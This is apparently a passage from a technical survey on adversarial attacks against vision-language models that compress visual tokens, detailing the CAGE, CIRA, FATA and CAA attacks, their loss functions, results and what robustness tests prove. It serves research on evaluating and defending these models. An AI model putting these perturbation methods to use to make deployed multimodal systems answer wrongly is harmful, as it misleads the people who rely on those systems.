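where P is the attacker's chance of being right, λ is a security parameter such as the length of the key, and ξ is a negligible function, one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ. If ξ(λ) were 2^−λ, an 80-bit key would leave the attacker an advantage of about 8 × 10⁻²⁵, and every further bit would halve it. Anybody who finds a feasible attack with a noticeably larger advantage has broken the cipher.

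For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness as the worst loss an attacker can cause within the perturbation bound, averaged over images:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where x′ differs from x by at most ε

Here x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, f(x′) the classifier's output and y the correct answer. Robust accuracy is similar but counts right and wrong answers instead of measuring the loss. Both measures get worse gradually as ε grows, and no particular value means that the classifier is broken. The adversarially trained classifier that kept 47% accuracy in 2018 was a success by the field's standards, although a cipher that protected 47% of messages would be useless. No one knows of a setting like λ that would let a designer make the attacker's chances negligible.

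NIST contrasts cryptography, where designers can often prove that an algorithm is secure, with machine learning, where most mitigations are used because they seem to work. This overstates how secure ciphers are known to be. NIST is referring to information-theoretic proofs, which hold against unlimited computing power, and everyday ciphers such as AES have no such proof. People trust AES largely because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. The practical difference is that similar attempts have broken most defences for classifiers.

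Most classifiers also have no key. Kerckhoffs allowed the defender one secret, while a strict white-box test allows none except fresh random numbers, so the machine-learning norm is stricter than the principle behind it. The owner can keep a model's millions of weights private, but they make a poor key. Replacing them means training the model again, and an attacker can do damage with weights that are merely similar, whereas a similar key doesn't work against a good cipher. According to NIST, several studies found that the decision boundaries of different models intersect, which helps explain why an attack computed on one model can work on another.

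Kerckhoffs's argument from leaks also applies to classifiers, but how strongly it applies depends on where the model runs. Anybody who owns a phone can take apart the apps on it. A 2021 survey, cited in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. A model that runs only on its owner's servers is harder to steal, but outsiders can still learn about it by sending queries. NIST says that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that such attacks work less well on real cloud services than research papers suggest.

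How hard a defence is to replace also matters. Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so replacing this defence requires training the model again, and NIST describes adversarial training as expensive.

Outsiders with access to the code found weaknesses in thirteen machine-learning defences that the inventors had missed. But scrutiny seems to have led to fewer repairs here than in ordinary software. Park and Park assume that somebody fixes the flaws that good hackers report, but researchers who defeat a classifier's defence often have no fix to offer and can only warn people not to rely on it.

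The argument about measuring strength by the size of the secret does not carry over, because a classifier without a key has no key count for its designer to publish. Except for the few defences with proofs, the evidence that a classifier is robust is that attacks on it have failed, and even a strong attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. The attacker's knowledge therefore matters more in testing a classifier than in testing a cipher.

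### Do real attackers know that much?

The best argument against the norm is that white-box tests prepare defenders for attackers who rarely appear. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta and Norton, searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had blurred the company's logo in 23 of the 100, cropped images in 20 and left out the company's name in 16, none of which requires computing a gradient.

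This is good evidence that crude methods are common but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. They would have missed any page that made the detector confidently wrong, and Tramèr and colleagues note that projected gradient descent tends to produce abnormally confident mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot tell for certain how a phisher made a given page. In slides for a 2023 talk, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

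They also argue that a model is only one part of a system. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity before a classifier judges the post's content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check stopped them. The check for automation also stops people from sending thousands of queries to learn how the system reacts.

Worst-case tests may then direct effort to the wrong place. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to weigh the cost of a countermeasure against the likelihood and damage of the attack. Adversarial training, for example, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which affects every user even if no attack ever comes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from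 a public list of case studies. In some, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The paper recommends other security measures as cheaper and quicker. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders have no access to such a system's gradients, and it is not designed to answer their queries, while most defences against gradient-based attacks are expensive.

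*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the threat models behind the six most studied kinds of attack with answers from 271 practitioners. All of these threat models applied to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available in practice.

Apruzzese and colleagues foresee the objection that a defence designed only for poorly informed attackers violates Kerckhoffs's principle. They reply that such attackers are a likely threat, so defences against them deserve research. This is a good reason to use such a defence, but it gives no reason to expect the defence to hold once an attacker understands it.

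Attackers can also succeed without inside knowledge. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors whose workings were hidden from them. They saw only the probability of phishing that each detector assigned to a page. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the winners needed only 320 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues stress how much expertise and time this took, noting that the winning pair made their last submission on day 42.

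Most of these examples come from spam, phishing and intrusion detection, where attackers may never learn why an attempt failed. They are a poor guide to a vision-language model with a public encoder, because an attacker can compute the encoder's gradients on their own computer and see the chatbot's answer to any picture they upload.

### What a restricted threat model has to justify

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and object mainly when companies are expected to prioritise such attacks over common ones. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test of one spam filter, whose attackers cannot reach the model directly, will look very different from a test of a self-driving car's worst-case robustness. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*,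 similarly accept secrecy as one measure among many but not as the main protection.

A tester may assume that an attacker has limited knowledge, but has to justify each gap. Labelling the attacker "gray-box" is not enough. Apruzzese and colleagues found one group of researchers using "white-box" for almost the same attacker that another group called "gray-box". They suggest dropping these terms and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component of the system is perfect, limited or zero. An attacker who knows the model perfectly but knows nothing about how its input is prepared has only limited knowledge of the system. For a compressed vision-language model, the list would cover at least the encoder, the compression mechanism, the token budget K and the language model. For each item the attacker supposedly lacks, the tester should explain why the attacker could not download it,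 infer it from the system's answers or get it from an employee.

The tester also has to estimate how long the secret will stay hidden from the attacker, because otherwise nobody knows how long a good test result will hold. Suppose the operator of a spam filter keeps its thresholds secret and lets each account send 50 messages a day. If an attacker needs 45,000 messages to work out the thresholds, that would take 900 days with one account but nine days with 100. The operator could then promise to change the thresholds every week, and others could check whether 45,000 is realistic and whether a spammer could get more than 100 accounts.

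Testers can also vary what the attacker knows. Apruzzese and colleagues praise the developers of FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic, for doing this. The developers first tested it against attackers who did not know it existed, and these attackers failed. The developers then gradually gave the attackers more knowledge and greater abilities. If only the attacker's knowledge changes between two tests, the difference in results indicates how much of the protection depends on the attacker's ignorance.

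## How attacks are tuned when the budget is unknown

An attacker who does not know the token budget K can still prepare for its likely values. CAGE, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, works this way. They present it as a diagnostic tool and did not release an automated version.

### Effort spent on discarded tokens

CAGE starts from a weakness in *VEAttack*, which treats all patch tokens of an image alike. *VEAttack* targets the patch tokens and leaves out the CLS token because the language model in LLaVA receives only the patches. On VQA-v2 with ε = 2/255, distorting only the patches lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 42.9%. Distorting the CLS token as well made the attack weaker, with accuracy at 46.4%, and distorting only the CLS token left it at 56.0%.

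Compression brings the same problem back. If a compressor keeps 64 of 576 tokens, the other 512 reach the language model only as traces in merged tokens, if at all. Most of VEAttack's distortion still goes into those 512. The perturbation bound ε limits the total distortion an attacker can cause, so distorting a patch of sky leaves less for the road sign the user asks about. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this an optimization-inference mismatch because the attacker tunes the perturbation on all the tokens, but the model answers from a small subset.

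### A survival probability for each token

CAGE treats K as a random variable. The tester chooses a prior, a probability for each budget the model might use. CAGE then ranks the tokens by the attention they receive in the vision encoder, starting with rank 0 for the highest. A compressor that keeps the top K tokens keeps the token with rank rᵢ only if K is larger than rᵢ. The token's survival probability is therefore

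πᵢ = P(K > rᵢ)

In their main experiments Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider every budget from 16 to 192 equally likely, which makes 177 possible values. Three tokens show what follows:

- A token with rank 10 survives under every budget in the range, so π = 1.
- A token with rank 100 survives if K is between 101 and 192. That is 92 of the 177 values, so π = 92/177, or about 0.52.
- A token with rank 200 never survives, so π = 0.

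A token's probability of surviving falls linearly from rank 15 to rank 192, by 1/177 per rank. In LLaVA, 384 of the 576 tokens have no chance of surviving under this prior. The probabilities add up to 104, the average budget.

CAGE measures how badly the attack has distorted a token by comparing its vector z in the attacked image with its vector in the clean one:

dᵢ = 1 − cos(zᵢ attacked, zᵢ clean)

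This is 0 if the vector still points in the same direction and 1 if it has turned by a right angle. The main part of CAGE's loss, called expected feature disruption, is the average distortion weighted by survival probability:

L_EFD = Σ πᵢdᵢ / Σ πᵢ

Each of the 16 highest-ranked tokens has a weight of 1/104, about five and a half times the 1/576 it would have in an equal average.

In the nine-patch image from the discussion of compressors, for example, the most attended patches were 5, 6, 8 and 4, in that order. If K is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, patches 5 and 6 always survive, patch 8 survives with probability 2/3 and patch 4 with probability 1/3. One perturbation might distort every patch by 0.2, while another distorts patches 5, 6 and 8 by 0.5 and the other six by 0.05. Both have a plain average of 0.2, so an attacker who weights all patches equally has no reason to prefer either.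 But L_EFD is 0.20 for the even perturbation and 0.45 for the concentrated one.

A perturbation also changes the encoder's attention, which changes the token ranking. CAGE therefore recomputes the ranks and survival probabilities at every step of projected gradient descent.

### Getting distorted tokens past the compressor

Expected feature disruption rewards distortion in tokens that already rank high, but it gives the attacker no reliable way to raise the rank of a badly distorted token. If such a token ranks too low, the compressor drops it, along with the distortion.

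CAGE closes this gap with a second term, rank distortion alignment. It converts the distortions and the attention scores sᵢ into two sets of positive numbers that each add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(dᵢ) / Σ exp(dⱼ)

qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

and rewards agreement between them:

L_RDA = Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose three tokens have distortions of 1, 0.5 and 0. If their attention scores are also 1, 0.5 and 0, L_RDA is about −1.02. If the scores are instead 0, 0.5 and 1, it is about −1.34. The attacker tries to raise L_RDA by shifting attention towards the distorted tokens. CAGE holds the distortion side fixed within each round, because otherwise the attacker could also improve the match by changing the distortions.

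The full loss is L_EFD + λL_RDA, with λ = 0.005. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the two parts on VQA-v2 with VisionZip. At K = 64, robust accuracy is 53.5% under VEAttack, 45.8% under expected feature disruption alone, and 43.0% under the full attack, so most of the gain comes from the survival weights. The alignment term lowers accuracy by a further 1.4 to 3 points at all six budgets they tried, a consistent but modest effect for a sample of 1,000 questions. Raising λ to 0.1 made the attack weaker than leaving the alignment term out when the model kept 192 or 576 tokens.

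CAGE can work without the exact value of K, but it needs a good estimate of which tokens are important. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by the size of an internal vector, which some researchers use to measure how much information a token carries. At K = 64, the model kept 60.6% accuracy under this version, so the attack was weaker than VEAttack, which uses no ranking. Even without compression, the model kept 65.2%, probably because the ranking steered the attack towards patches that matter little for the answer.

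### How much damage CAGE does

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested CAGE on LLaVA with the compressors VisionZip, VisPruner, DivPrune, FlowCut and PruMerge. They used 1,000 questions from each of VQA-v2, TextVQA and GQA. CAGE and VEAttack both had a perturbation bound of 2/255. The table gives accuracy on clean images, under VEAttack and under CAGE, in that order. Figures for compressed models are averages over the five compressors.

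| Tokens kept | TextVQA (%) | VQA-v2 (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 57.5 / 34.7 / 26.5 | 74.5 / 55.8 / 49.4 | 60.3 / 42.3 / 39.4 |
| 192 | 56.7 / 33.5 / 23.4 | 73.4 / 55.4 / 47.2 | 56.1 / 40.8 / 36.2 |
| 64 | 53.4 / 31.1 / 18.9 | 69.8 / 54.0 / 45.0 | 52.6 / 40.2 / 34.9 |
| 16 | 40.1 / 25.5 / 15.7 | 61.6 / 50.3 / 42.9 | 46.2 / 38.7 / 33.1 |
| 0 (no image) | 10.3 | 44.3 | 21.7 |

CAGE does more damage than VEAttack in every row with an image. The difference is largest on TextVQA, where accuracy at 64 tokens is 18.9% under CAGE and 31.1% under VEAttack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain that the answer to a TextVQA question often depends on a few patches that contain writing, so an attacker only needs to corrupt those few. On VQA-v2 with 16 tokens, CAGE lowers accuracy to slightly below the model's accuracy without any image.

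CAGE also beats VEAttack when the model keeps all 576 tokens and there is no compression to anticipate. On TextVQA its lead is 8.2 points with 576 tokens and 12.2 points with 64. The lead grows from 6.4 to 9.0 points on VQA-v2 and from 2.9 to 5.3 on GQA. More than half of CAGE's advantage at 64 tokens therefore seems to come from concentrating on important patches, which helps against any LLaVA model. The remaining advantage, roughly two to four points, appears only when the model discards tokens.

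CAGE is less effective against DivPrune because DivPrune ignores attention, which makes its choices harder to predict. At 64 tokens on VQA-v2, CAGE reduces accuracy to 48.3% with DivPrune and to between 43.0% and 45.2% with the other four compressors. Accuracy with DivPrune is still 6 points lower under CAGE than under VEAttack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that a diverse selection usually includes some of the most attended regions anyway.

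CAGE's advantage over VEAttack shrinks when the attacker may change pixels more. With VisionZip, 64 tokens and a bound of 8/255, accuracy on VQA-v2 is 43.2% under VEAttack and 42.2% under CAGE. At 192 tokens, VEAttack is stronger by 0.1 points. An attacker with this larger bound can ruin all the tokens and does not need to choose among them. Both results are also below the accuracy without an image, so a stronger attack would be hard to detect on this benchmark.

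Two features of the test favour CAGE. The prior covers budgets from 16 to 192, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested compressed models with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 192 tokens, so their attacker does not know K but has guessed the right range. They tried other ranges and chose this one as the best compromise. VEAttack also did less damage in their tests than in the original ones. Uncompressed LLaVA scored 55.8% on VQA-v2 under VEAttack in their tests, while *VEAttack* reports 42.9% at the same bound. The two groups used different samples, step sizes and scoring rules, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is larger than CAGE's whole advantage on this benchmark. In the ICML 2026 version, Zhang, Liu and colleagues softened their conclusion from saying that existing attacks can "substantially overestimate" the robustness of compressed models to saying that such attacks "cannot fully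 disclose" their vulnerabilities.

### Smaller gains on Qwen2.5-VL

Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model, with VisionZip, VisPruner and DivPrune. They resized all images to 336 × 336 pixels, which gives 144 visual tokens. CAGE was again at least as strong as VEAttack, but the difference was often small. With 72 tokens, average accuracy on GQA was 34.7% under CAGE and 35.2% under VEAttack. With 36 tokens, average accuracy on TextVQA was 18.2% under CAGE and 22.5% under VEAttack.

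The paper attributes the difference to the design of Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder merges neighbouring patches before passing them on. On this model, VEAttack therefore targets merged tokens, which are closer to what the language model receives.

This is probably only part of the explanation. The compressors still discard half or three quarters of the merged tokens, and VEAttack still treats the discarded tokens like the rest. CAGE leads on TextVQA by 11.3 points when LLaVA keeps 128 of its 576 tokens (22%), compared with 4.3 points when this model keeps 36 of 144 (25%). The prior may also have contributed. If Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept the range of 16 to 192 for this model, even the lowest-ranked of the 144 tokens would have a survival probability of 49/177, or 0.28. The weights would then differ much less between tokens than they do on LLaVA, and CAGE would behave more like VEAttack.

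*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, proposes a new token-pruning method and tests it on Qwen2.5-VL using images attacked with CAGE. The new method did better on these images than both FastV and the uncompressed model, but CAGE was not designed with it in mind.

### Failures that only compression causes

CAGE's attacker wants wrong answers, whether or not compression causes them. If an attacked image also fools the uncompressed model, compression did not cause the error. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CIRA, an attack that targets compression-specific failures.

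They count these failures with a paired test. An image-question pair qualifies only if the model answers correctly on the clean image both with all its tokens and after compression. They then run the attacked image both ways, and the failure rate is the share of qualifying pairs on which only the compressed model goes wrong. Suppose 800 pairs qualify and the compressed model fails on 400 of them under attack. If the uncompressed model also fails on 350 of those 400, the compression-specific failure rate is 50/800, or about 6%.

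Before designing the attack, Li and colleagues checked that the choice of tokens can cause such failures by itself. They took images on which VEAttack had caused a compression-specific failure with VisionZip and swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens for discarded ones, leaving the attacked image and K unchanged. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the answers. When they used the correct answer to choose which tokens to restore and which to remove, the swaps corrected 42.0%. Restoring useful tokens tended to help more when the attack had distorted those tokens less.

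These results suggest that CIRA uses a different strategy from CAGE, which corrupts the tokens that will survive compression. CIRA leaves the important tokens largely intact but lowers their ranking, so the compressor discards them. The uncompressed model still has these tokens and can answer.

One of the two parts of CIRA's loss reverses the token ranking. It rewards a high correlation between a token's rank number on the clean image, which is low for important tokens, and its attention score on the attacked image, so the most important tokens receive the lowest scores. This part does not involve K.

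The other part protects the content of displaced tokens, and here the attacker needs a range of possible budgets. Let rᶜ be a token's rank on the clean image and rᵃ its rank on the attacked image, this time counting from 1. At budget K the attack has displaced the token if rᶜ ≤ K < rᵃ, which means that the token would have survived before the attack but doesn't now. Its weight w is the share of budgets in the range for which this is true:

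w = max(0, min(K_max, rᵃ − 1) − max(K_min, rᶜ) + 1) / (K_max − K_min + 1)

Li and colleagues use budgets K from 32 to 192, which gives 161 budgets. Suppose a token falls from rank 20 to rank 100. On the clean image it survives at every budget, but now it drops out at the 68 budgets from 32 to 99, so w = 68/161, or about 0.42. If it falls to rank 300, it drops out at every budget and w = 1. A token that falls from rank 5 to rank 25 still survives at every budget, so w = 0. CIRA penalises the distortion of each token in proportion to w.

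In tests with VisionZip, Li and colleagues removed each of the attack's two parts in turn. Without the reversal of the ranking, the mean rate of compression-specific failures fell from 18.2% to 3.7%. Without the protection of displaced tokens, it fell only to 17.0%, but the attack made the uncompressed model wrong on 23.1% of the questions it had answered correctly, up from 6.9%. The attacker thus uses the range of budgets mainly to keep the uncompressed model's answers correct. Reversing the ranking, which makes the compressed model fail, requires no information about K.

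### What CIRA achieves

Li and colleagues tested CIRA on LLaVA-1.5 with 1,000 questions each from TextVQA, POPE (questions about whether an object is in the picture) and MME (yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning). They used four compressors, VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge and FastV, with budgets of 32, 64, 128 and 192 tokens. The perturbation bound was 4/255, twice that in CAGE's main test. The attacker computed one perturbation per image and reused it for every compressor and budget.

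Across all these settings, CIRA caused compression-specific failures in 20.35% of qualifying cases, compared with 5.92% for CAGE and 5.49% for VEAttack. CIRA made the uncompressed model fail on 6.92% of the questions it had answered correctly on clean images, compared with 50.20% for CAGE and 45.95% for VEAttack.

CAGE's rate is low because it breaks the uncompressed model so often that many of its successes cannot count as compression-specific, not because the attack is weak. CAGE is more useful for testing how low a compressed model's accuracy can go, while CIRA is better for measuring what an operator risks by switching compression on. The figures for the uncompressed model also independently confirm that CAGE does more damage than VEAttack, though by a smaller margin than in most of the tests in the CAGE paper.

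CIRA's failure rate rises as the budget shrinks, from 12.04% at 192 tokens to 28.78% at 32. The rate is highest with PruMerge, at 31.96%. With FastV it still averages about 16%, so an attacker who works only on the encoder can influence a ranking they cannot compute. As in the tests of CAGE, the attacker's budget range matched the tested budgets exactly, although other ranges gave similar results in a smaller experiment.

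Li and colleagues also ran the Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, which had access to the question and the language model. CAA caused compression-specific failures in only 3.24% of cases. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so the result shows only that CAA was poorly suited to a test in which one perturbation had to work for many compressors and budgets.

CIRA's results on newer models are mixed. Li and colleagues computed new perturbations for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, using each model's own encoder. On TextVQA, CIRA caused more compression-specific failures than CAGE and VEAttack with every compressor. On POPE and MME, it beat CAGE in only 8 of 16 combinations of model, benchmark and compressor. For instance, with PruMerge on Qwen3-VL, CAGE reached 13.1% on MME, while CIRA reached 6.5%. CIRA did much less damage to the uncompressed models throughout.

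The TextVQA results on Qwen3-VL call for some caution because VisionZip with 96 tokens lowers accuracy from 88.6% to 46.7% even without an attack. Few operators would accept such a loss, and only about half of the questions can qualify for the paired test.

### An attack that uses no budget

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, FATA, that requires no assumption about K. It picks the 64 tokens with the most attention on the clean image, lowers the attention they receive and keeps their content close to the original. On LLaVA with ε = 2/255, the uncompressed model retained 96.3% of its accuracy. Of the questions that it still answered correctly and that the compressed model had answered correctly on the clean image, the compressed model got 22.1% wrong under attack. CAGE's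 rate was 43.1%, but the uncompressed model retained only 36.6% of its accuracy. FATA's rate was still 14.5% without the part that lowers attention, so the change in ranking accounts for only about a third of the 22.1%.

The experiment differs from ordinary use in two ways. Yan and colleagues selected questions that LLaVA answered correctly with the picture and incorrectly with a black one, which makes the sample unusually sensitive to damage. They also refilled all 576 positions with copies of the kept or merged tokens before passing them to the language model. They report higher failure rates on Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, but with modified attacks. The Qwen3.5 version uses the correct answers, gradients from the whole model and the budgets, so its results are weak evidence of what an attacker without them could do.

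## What a budget-unaware attack proves and what it does not

CAGE, CIRA and FATA all damage compressed models even though the attacker does not know the token budget K. Whether a result from this kind of attack also applies to an attacker who knows K depends on whether the attack succeeded.

### One attack gives only a ceiling

A model's answer to a question about an image is robust if it is correct and no change within the perturbation bound ε makes it wrong. The worst-case robust accuracy, R*, is the share of questions with robust answers:

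R*(K) = average over questions of [ min c(x + δ, K) ]

Here c is 1 if the model answers correctly with K tokens and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum runs over every perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε.

Nobody can find this minimum by trying every perturbation. With ε = 2/255, each of the 338,688 values in a LLaVA image can take up to five whole-number levels. The number of possible images has more than 236,000 digits. An attack searches this space with the help of gradients and ends up with a single perturbation per image. If the model answers wrongly, the question isn't robust. If the model answers correctly, some other perturbation may still fool it. For any attack A, therefore,

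R*(K) ≤ R_A(K)

where R_A is the robust accuracy that a tester measures under that attack. Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly on clean images, and an attack makes three of these answers wrong. R* is then at most 50%. If another attack breaks one of the remaining five, the ceiling falls to 40%. The four correct answers that are left may all be robust, or none of them may be.

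In the tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues on VQA-v2, with VisionZip and K = 64, CAGE lowered the upper bound on R* from VEAttack's 53.5% to 43.0% on the same model. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a sampling error of about three points either way. A lower bound on R* would require a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the answer.

### Taking knowledge away from the attacker

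An attacker who knows the token budget K can choose a different perturbation for each budget, while an attacker who doesn't know K has to use the same one for all of them. Suppose a model keeps either 64 or 192 tokens, with equal probability. Perturbation A makes it fail only with 64 tokens, perturbation B only with 192, and no perturbation works for both. Accuracy is then 0% against the informed attacker, who always succeeds, and 50% against the uninformed attacker, who succeeds half the time. If one perturbation worked for both budgets, the uninformed attacker could use it, and accuracy would be 0% against either attacker.

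The general rule is

average over K of [ min over δ of c ] ≤ min over δ of [ average over K of c ]

The left side describes the best attacker who knows K, and the right side describes the best attacker who does not. The right side can never be smaller, because the informed attacker can ignore K and use the same perturbation every time. Hiding K from the attacker can therefore only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged.

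A real attack may also be weaker than the best attack possible with the same knowledge. The accuracy measured with a budget-unaware attack can therefore exceed R* both because the attacker does not know K and because the search is imperfect. A single test cannot separate these two effects, and R* is also unknown, so high robust accuracy may mean that the model is robust, that the attacker needed K, or that the attack was poor.

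### Four sentences and one test

Suppose a research group had tested the model with VisionZip and K = 64 before CAGE appeared, using only VEAttack. They might have been tempted to write any of these sentences:

1. "An attacker who does not know the token budget can lower accuracy from 69.3% to 53.5%." The test supports this, because the group has the images that did it. No later attack can make it false.
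2. "An attacker who knows the token budget can lower accuracy at least as far." The test supports this too. The informed attacker can submit the same images.
3. "No attacker can lower accuracy below 53.5% within this perturbation bound." The test does not support this, because it turns a ceiling on R* into a floor.
4. "No attacker who lacks the token budget can lower accuracy below 53.5%." This is more modest, but the test does not support it either. CAGE's attacker also lacks K, and lowered accuracy to 43.0%.

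A budget-unaware attack that succeeds proves the model is vulnerable, because one harmful perturbation is enough. The attacker's ignorance of K makes this result stronger, since the operator can't blame a leak or fix the problem by guarding K more carefully. No number of failed attacks proves the model is robust, and failures are even weaker evidence when the attacker doesn't know K, because an attacker who did might have succeeded.

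A successful attack is evidence only about the conditions tested. CAGE's results on LLaVA hold for five compressors at certain budgets, and they do not show that the same images would work against a compressor that chooses tokens differently.

### When compression seems to protect

The difference between a ceiling and a guarantee matters most when researchers compare budgets. Since clean accuracy also falls with K, it seems fair to ask what share of it a model retains under attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this conditional robust accuracy:

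CRA = R / C

where R is accuracy under attack and C is clean accuracy at the same K. The percentages below follow from their averages over five compressors on LLaVA. Each cell gives CRA under VEAttack and then under CAGE.

| Tokens kept | GQA | TextVQA | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 70.1 / 65.3 | 60.3 / 46.1 | 74.9 / 66.3 |
| 192 | 72.7 / 64.5 | 59.1 / 41.3 | 75.5 / 64.3 |
| 64 | 76.4 / 66.3 | 58.2 / 35.4 | 77.4 / 64.5 |
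| 32 | 78.8 / 68.3 | 60.6 / 37.9 | 78.0 / 65.9 |
| 16 | 83.8 / 71.6 | 63.6 / 39.2 | 81.7 / 69.6 |

Under VEAttack, the model generally retains a larger share of its clean accuracy as K shrinks. On GQA, it retains 70.1% with all its tokens and 83.8% with 16. From these figures alone, one might conclude that compression protects the model, perhaps by discarding tokens that the attacker has distorted.

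Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked at the tokens themselves and found nearly the opposite. Under VEAttack, the tokens that received the most attention were also the most distorted on average. A compressor that ranks tokens by attention therefore keeps badly damaged tokens and discards cleaner ones.

The ratio rises anyway because VEAttack fits some budgets better than others. When the model keeps fewer tokens, more of the attack's distortion is wasted. On GQA, CAGE lowers accuracy by 2.9 points more than VEAttack when the model keeps every token, and by 5.6 points more when it keeps 16. VEAttack's ceiling is therefore looser at the smaller budget, and CRA counts the wasted distortion as robustness. Comparing two models' ceilings does not show which model has the higher R*, particularly if the attack suits one of them better.

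Under CAGE the steady rise disappears. On TextVQA the ratio falls from 46.1% with all tokens to 35.4% with 64, then recovers to 39.2% with 16. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain that at moderate budgets the model can still answer most clean questions from the surviving tokens, but CAGE corrupts those tokens, so R falls faster than C. At very small budgets the attack can do little more damage while C keeps falling, so the ratio rises again. The dips on GQA and VQA-v2 are only a point or two, too small to mean much with 1,000 questions.

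A stronger attack does not remove the whole problem. Even under CAGE, the ratio on GQA is higher with 16 tokens than with 576. Part of the fault lies in the ratio, because C includes questions that the model can answer without the image. No attack is likely to take away many of these answers, and they make up a growing share of C as compression makes the model blinder. A simple correction is to subtract the accuracy without an image, B, from both figures:

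(R − B) / (C − B)

On VQA-v2, where B is 44.3%, the corrected ratio under VEAttack is 38% with all tokens and 35% with 16, so the apparent protection disappears even under the weaker attack. On GQA, the ratio still rises from 53% to 69% under VEAttack, but under CAGE it is about 46% with either number of tokens. On TextVQA, it falls from 34% to 18% under CAGE. After both corrections, there is no clear sign on any of the three benchmarks that compression protects LLaVA. The correction is rough because a model can do worse with a misleading image than with no image, and all these ratios are still upper bounds.

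The pattern also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL, the uncorrected ratio for TextVQA falls even under VEAttack, from 54.1% with all 144 tokens to 43.2% with 36.

### More access does not mean a stronger attack

One might object that a test with a well-informed attacker also gives only an upper bound on robustness, and sometimes a loose one. In tests by Li and colleagues, CAA had greater access than CIRA but caused far fewer compression-specific failures (3.24% against 20.35%).

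CAA makes unimportant tokens outrank important ones inside the language model. Li and colleagues aimed it at the model's second layer, with ε = 4/255 and 100 steps. They computed one perturbation for each image-question pair and reused it for every compressor and budget. CAA's attacker therefore had more access than CIRA's but could not adapt the image to the budget K in use, so the experiment tested the effect of access to the language model and did not test the effect of knowing the budget.

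Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who designed CAA, had instead tuned it to a known compressor and retention rate, by default FastV at the second layer with 20% of the tokens kept. They set ε at 32/255, eight times the bound in the CIRA tests. They compared the share of clean accuracy that a model retained with and without compression, and found an average gap of 47.61 percentage points. This gap is a different measure from the failure rate, so the two results don't contradict each other.

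The averages only partly support the idea that a mismatch between attack and compressor explains CAA's poor showing. The mismatch arises because three of the four compressors that Li and colleagues used choose tokens before the language model. The table gives mean rates of compression-specific failures, calculated from their results. "Other three" means VisionZip, VisPruner and PruMerge.

| Model | Compressor | CAA (%) | CIRA (%) |
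|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | FastV | 3.0 | 16.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | other three | 3.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 | FastV | 21.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 | other three | 12.3 | 15.2 |

On both newer models, CAA does better than CIRA on all three benchmarks against FastV, the compressor CAA was built for, but worse on average against the other compressors. On LLaVA, CAA does no better against FastV than against the rest. Even with 128 tokens, close to the 115 that CAA's default setting would keep, it causes failures in only 2.2% of cases, compared with 10.9% for CIRA. The small perturbation bound probably hurt CAA, especially since its original version changes only the least important patches, but this does not explain why CAA worked so much better on the newer models.

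Yan and colleagues also tested CAA on LLaVA, with ε at only 2/255, and report a failure rate of 15.7%, nearly five times the figure from Li and colleagues. They leave out questions that the uncompressed model gets wrong under attack, but CAA causes too few such errors for this to explain the difference. They also chose questions that depend heavily on the picture, which probably matters more. In the same set-up, FATA reached 14.5% even without the part that lowers attention. CAA may also have been working badly, since the model answered 77.4% of TextVQA questions correctly under CAA with all its tokens and 81.5% with 192, although CAA is supposed to harm only the compressed model.

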